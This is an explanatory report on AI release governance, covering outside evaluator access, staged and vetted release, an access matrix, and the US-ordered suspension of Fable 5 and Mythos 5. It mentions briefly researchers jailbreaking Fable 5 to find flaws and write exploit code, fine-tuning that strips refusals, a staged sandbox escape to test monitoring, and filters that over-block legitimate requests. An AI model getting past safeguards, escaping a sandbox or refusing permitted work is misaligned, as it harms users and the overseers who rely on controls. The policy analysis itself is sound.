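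Editorial control became the main dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but doesn't ask to approve the full text, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major cuts.

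Companies have a legitimate concern about secrecy, because an outside tester with an employee's access learns things that a competitor would pay for. But a fact can be both secret and relevant to safety. For example, a detail of the training method may explain why a model deceives its users. Deeper access therefore gives the company more grounds for cutting material from a report. Letting evaluators disclose that something is missing, and whether it affects their conclusions, is a sensible compromise, but readers can't see the missing material and still have to trust the evaluators' judgement of it.

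Financial auditors face the same tension, and companies pay them too. Casper and colleagues describe how American law sets common standards for auditors, requires them to avoid conflicts of interest, and has a regulator enforce the rules. AI evaluators are not yet subject to a comparable system, and the companies choose them and give them access voluntarily.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk, since permission to interview staff is of little use if they won't answer. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders.

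Anthropic has since done more to keep its promise than OpenAI has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

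On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, a voluntary accord to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators that it and other companies had signed at the White House in September.

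It is too early to tell whether either arrangement makes models safer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a practical way to find out. The developer makes specific safety claims, and the evaluators try to verify or disprove them in public. For instance, a developer might claim that its monitoring would detect within an hour an agent that had left its sandbox, and evaluators could test that claim with a staged escape. Apollo warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions about development. A company that learned its claim was false could still release the model.

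## Release options between closed and open

A company that gets a worrying report from an evaluator has options between cancelling the model and releasing it to everybody. It can release the model in stages, offer it only to people it has vetted, or host its strongest models and publish the weights of the weaker ones. These options differ mainly in how much of the release the company can later undo.

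| Option | Who gets the model | What the developer can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release of weights | Everyone, in steps | Hold back versions it has not yet published | Control ends with the last step |
| Hosted access for vetted users | Chosen organisations | Monitor, change or withdraw the model | Somebody has to choose, and everyone else waits |
| Early access for defenders | Organisations that maintain or protect software | The same | The head start ends when a rival publishes a similar model |
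| Gated download | Approved applicants, who each hold a copy | Refuse new applicants | One leak makes the model public |
| Open weights below a capability threshold | Everyone for weaker models, customers for stronger ones | Keep control of the stronger models | Other developers may set the threshold higher |

### Staged release

GPT-2 is the usual example of staged release. OpenAI published the smallest of four versions in February 2019 and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between those releases, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for misuse of the smaller versions, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of any.

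Releasing smaller versions of a model first assumes that their abilities are a good guide to what the larger ones can do. That was reasonable for GPT-2, whose larger versions mostly wrote better prose. It is riskier for hacking, where Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in April 2026 that no earlier model had completed.

A developer can also give some groups access first, as Z.ai did when it released GLM-5.3 to security partners two weeks before everyone else. Two weeks may be long enough to find flaws but is rarely long enough to fix them, since the makers of Firefox and Chromium took more than 70 days on average to fix a reported flaw.

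### Vetted users and early access for defenders

Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos Preview private and gave a few organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* reports Anthropic's claim that the model could find severe flaws in "every major operating system and web browser", including one that had gone unnoticed for nearly three decades. The programme was meant to let defenders fix such flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

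On 9 June 2026 Anthropic sold one underlying model as two products. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5 as dangerous, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

Anthropic set these filters to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Tightening a filter can block many more legitimate requests for each extra malicious one it stops. In an invented example, customers send a million requests about computer security a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. A filter that stops 90 per cent of the malicious requests and 1 per cent of the others blocks 900 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. If tightening the filter raises those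 rates to 99 per cent and 5 per cent, it blocks 90 more malicious requests and about 40,000 more legitimate ones.

Customers complained about interventions by Claude's filters. Joseph Perla, who runs a company that routes requests between models, said the interventions were part of the reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic announced in September that its filters would intervene 85 per cent less often on medical and biological questions, and that some users would see roughly 60 per cent fewer interventions over cybersecurity. These figures reflect the gain in convenience but don't measure the increase in dangerous requests that get through.

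Vetting partly solves this problem, because a developer can relax the filters only for people whose work requires it. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme had three levels in the version that Claw Times describes. Ordinary customers got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got a version that interfered less with tasks such as analysing malware and checking that a fix works. A few defenders of critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would also help them stage attacks on their own systems.

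But vetting takes time, which the victim of an attack may not have. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said the company turned to GLM-5.2 during the July break-in because Fable 5's filters couldn't identify its work as defensive (Formosa Deportiva, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, a reprint of a CNBC report). A developer could prevent some of these cases by vetting likely targets in advance, though a small firm may not know that it is a likely target.

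### Gated downloads and capability thresholds

Some research requires a model's weights. For models that are too dangerous to publish but useful to science, *Beyond the Binary* suggests verified-access programmes that let only credentialed researchers download the weights. Its examples are dbGaP and the UK Biobank, which share genetic and health data with approved researchers under security rules.

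A gated download becomes less secure as more people get access. If a developer approves 100 laboratories and each has a 1 in 200 chance of leaking the files in any year, the chance of at least one leak is 39 per cent in the first year and 92 per cent over five years. For the riskiest models, a sandbox on the developer's servers is safer, and *Beyond the Binary* also recommends this. Researchers can experiment there without downloading the weights, much as outside evaluators can.

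*Beyond the Binary*, which the Centre for Future Generations published in 2025 and reissued in February 2026, combines these options into a rule that developers should open a model only as far as they can show is safe. According to the paper, open release is likely to remain appropriate for most models, but some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

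Tse and colleagues add that the threshold should be stricter for a downloadable model than for a hosted one. A host can accept a somewhat more dangerous model because its filters and monitoring reduce the risk, but a downloadable model has to be safe enough without them.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes three tiers of access. Anyone could use deliberately limited models for learning, even anonymously. People who want more capable models for research would have to register and prove their identity. Models at or near the frontier would go only to vetted organisations for approved purposes. The proposal is meant to avoid both giving everyone unrestricted access to each new capability and locking down harmless systems out of fear of the frontier ones.

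However, the top tier is defined relative to the frontier, which moves every few months. A model could therefore drop out of the tier just because a better one had appeared, while remaining just as useful to an attacker. A threshold based on what a model can do, such as complete a simulated attack on a company network, would not loosen as better models appear.

A threshold also protects people only if other developers respect it. *Beyond the Binary* gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make biological or similar weapons. Meanwhile DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. These benchmarks don't measure weapon-making ability, so R1 may have been safer than its scores suggest, but no common standard required anyone to check.

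### Working one decision through an access matrix

Developers usually make these choices case by case and explain little. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) quotes Meta's chief executive as saying the company would stop releasing its models openly if their abilities changed so much that doing so felt irresponsible. Meta had not explained how it would decide. OpenAI's safety framework at the time mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties, but had no criteria for who counted as trusted.

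Kembery and Reed want each developer to adopt a "responsible access policy" that commits it in advance to a procedure for granting and withdrawing access. The policy centres on a matrix of four user groups and four kinds of access. For each combination, the developer judges whether there is strong evidence that access would be safe and highly beneficial, whether more research is needed, or whether the evidence suggests that the harm might outweigh the benefit.

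The matrix is a template with hypothetical values, so the ratings below are invented too. Suppose a developer has a new model that is very good at finding software flaws. In tests, the filters stopped nearly all requests for help with an attack, but a day of fine-tuning removed the model's refusals.

| Users | Chat | API | Fine-tuning through an API | Download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and AI safety institutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | More research |
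| Trusted auditors and partners | Yes | Yes | More research | No |
| Research community | Yes | More research | No | No |
| General public | Yes | More research | No | No |

The developer lets the public use the chat product because the filters work and a person typing by hand can't check thousands of programs for flaws. An API is riskier because a customer could automate the search. Kembery and Reed suggest a period of close monitoring when the evidence is unclear, so the developer begins with 200 API customers and reviews their use after three months.

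Fine-tuning removes the model's refusals, so the developer doesn't let the public or most researchers do it. It lets a government institute fine-tune the model on the developer's servers to find out how dangerous the model becomes. Auditors can't fine-tune the model until the developer is able to check each fine-tuning job. The institute also wants a copy of the weights, but the developer first wants to know how well the institute would protect them.

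The developer then publishes two commitments. It will open the API to everyone if the trial reveals no serious misuse and the makers of the most widely used affected software have released fixes. If somebody finds a jailbreak that works for many kinds of attack, it will restrict the API to the trial customers again within a day. Such commitments help customers plan and make it harder for the developer to lower its standards when a competitor releases something.

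Developers can't make the same promise of withdrawal for the last column, so a "yes" there requires much stronger evidence. The boxes are also less independent than the matrix makes them look, since a leak of the institute's copy would make every "no" meaningless. Nor does the matrix distinguish between two groups that use the same API with different filters, as the users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do. A developer could fix that by adding a column for access with relaxed safeguards.

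### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic had no agreed rule for when to withdraw a model. Fortune (2026) reports that on 2 June President Trump signed an executive order to create a framework for companies to voluntarily show the government powerful models up to 30 days before wider release. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

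On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included people living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everybody. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

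| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

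The danger posed by the jailbreak remains disputed. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites press reports that the jailbreak gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding previously unknown flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor flaws that were already known. It later reported that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

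If this is right, the order kept nothing from attackers that they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the letter it received gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company has since proposed that the industry score jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easily others can find them. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low for added ability, though a score from someone other than the model's developer would be more convincing.

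During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked closely with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

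The legal basis for the order was new and doubtful. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026) that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI began the release with about 20 companies.

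Accounts differ on how much say the government had over these customers. Quartz (2026) quotes a memo in which Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, though it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It also objected to making such a process permanent, because that would keep the best tools from businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners.

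Both sides of the debate about openness can cite these events. A government that thought a model was dangerous got it switched off within hours, although Anthropic had deployed it to hundreds of millions of people. If the jailbreak had been as serious as the government feared, switching the model off would have been extremely valuable, and nobody could have done that with published weights. But the same power let officials take the model away from all those people for nearly three weeks, because of a technique almost none of them had used, without giving Anthropic a detailed reason. Anyone who had downloaded Kimi K2.7, including attackers, could keep using it throughout.

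### What restriction costs

Haitham Mengad, whose company makes AI tools for music, told Dawn that losing Fable 5 made him realise how much he relied on it. Another founder, Oren Michels, said that building a product on one frontier model makes it less reliable. Dawn also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on the marketplace OpenRouter fell from 55 to 33 per cent between January and June. The suspension of Fable 5 began in mid-June, so it can't explain much of that drop. A business that wants to keep using a hosted model can reduce its dependence by keeping a downloaded one in reserve, even if it is weaker.

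Restriction can also raise prices, because a developer can charge more when its customers have no alternative. Open models give them an alternative, which can be cheaper. In AISI's hacking tests, an attempt with GLM-5.2 cost about half as much as one with Claude Opus. Several companies can host the same open model, but most of the first hosts of Kimi K3 charged the same price as its developer, Moonshot. Competition between models therefore probably keeps prices down more than competition between hosts. Closed developers also sell cheaper models. OpenAI charged a fifth as much for the smallest version of GPT-5.6 as for the largest.

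Limiting the most capable models to vetted users concentrates power, because a few companies and officials decide which hospitals, banks and software makers get the best protection. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights spread the ability to develop, evaluate and govern AI beyond a few rich countries and laboratories. Developers can also adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect. The economic evidence is indirect. *Beyond the Binary* cites an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2 per cent of national GDP in the long run, but concedes that few studies have measured the effect of open-weight models.

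**Privacy.** A host can catch misuse only if it watches what customers do. For Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days so it could study jailbreaks, and it admitted that the policy was losing it goodwill. OpenAI reviews conversations across an account when its filters flag suspicious activity. A hospital or law firm that can't accept such conditions has to run its own model. OpenAI says it is working on privacy-preserving ways to detect misuse, which could reduce this problem.

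**National independence.** The June order gave other countries a reason to worry about relying on American models. It excluded all foreigners, including allies, and the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American. Mistral presents its open models as part of France's route to AI sovereignty, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also argues that open models enable sovereignty.

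A downloaded model gives a country only partial independence. The country can keep using the model whatever Washington or Beijing decides, but it may still need American chips to run it and a foreign developer to make the next version. It also gets any backdoor or political bias in the weights. Developers could also stop releasing open models. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told Dawn that if governments consider models like Mythos risky, China will not want them to be open either.

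### The July letter and Anthropic's refusal to sign

On 24 July, 25 technology companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter opposing broad restrictions on open-weight models. More than 270 had signed it within two weeks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the effort to the release of Kimi K3, which approached the performance of American frontier models at a much lower cost.

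The signatories accept that open weights carry distinct risks, but argue that a few closed models are dangerous single points of failure and can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI had disclosed that week is a good example, since outsiders could not see what the agents involved were doing. According to Ergocun (2026), in *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*, the signatories also want the government to widen access to computing power and invest in shared datasets and evaluation methods.

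Many of the signatories profit from open models. Nvidia sells processors to companies that run models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent computers to them. Palantir builds products on top of models, and its chief executive had complained a few weeks earlier about what frontier developers charge. AI Central's *Cui Bono* reports that 179 start-ups sent the White House a separate letter describing access to cheap foreign models as a matter of commercial survival. Because of these interests, the number of signatories is weak evidence that open weights are safe, though their arguments may still be right.

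OpenAI and Google, which mainly sell access to closed models, joined within days. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was then the only frontier developer to have declined. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a blog post on 27 July, and three disagreements in the post probably explain why Anthropic stayed out.

The signatories defend distillation as a legitimate way to improve a model. Amodei, who has accused Chinese companies of using it to copy Claude, wants governments to stop industrial-scale distillation. He also asks for mandatory safety tests and tighter control of advanced chips.

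Amodei's deepest disagreement is with the idea that openness will favour defenders. In the post, published by Anthropic, he says it is at least as likely to favour attackers. A capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. Even Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use, was a very large undertaking. Amodei presents this as a worry that developers should test before release, and the 2025 laboratory trial with novices was too small to settle it. Still, the argument about single points of failure doesn't resolve the worry, because a second supplier helps a hospital whose first model has been switched off but doesn't help anyone make a vaccine faster than a virus spreads.

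Anthropic also has interests at stake, since limits on chips and distillation would, as AI Central points out, protect the money Anthropic has spent on training. Mandatory tests would bind Anthropic as well, but they would add less to its costs than to a small company's when it publishes its first powerful model, because Anthropic already runs many such tests.
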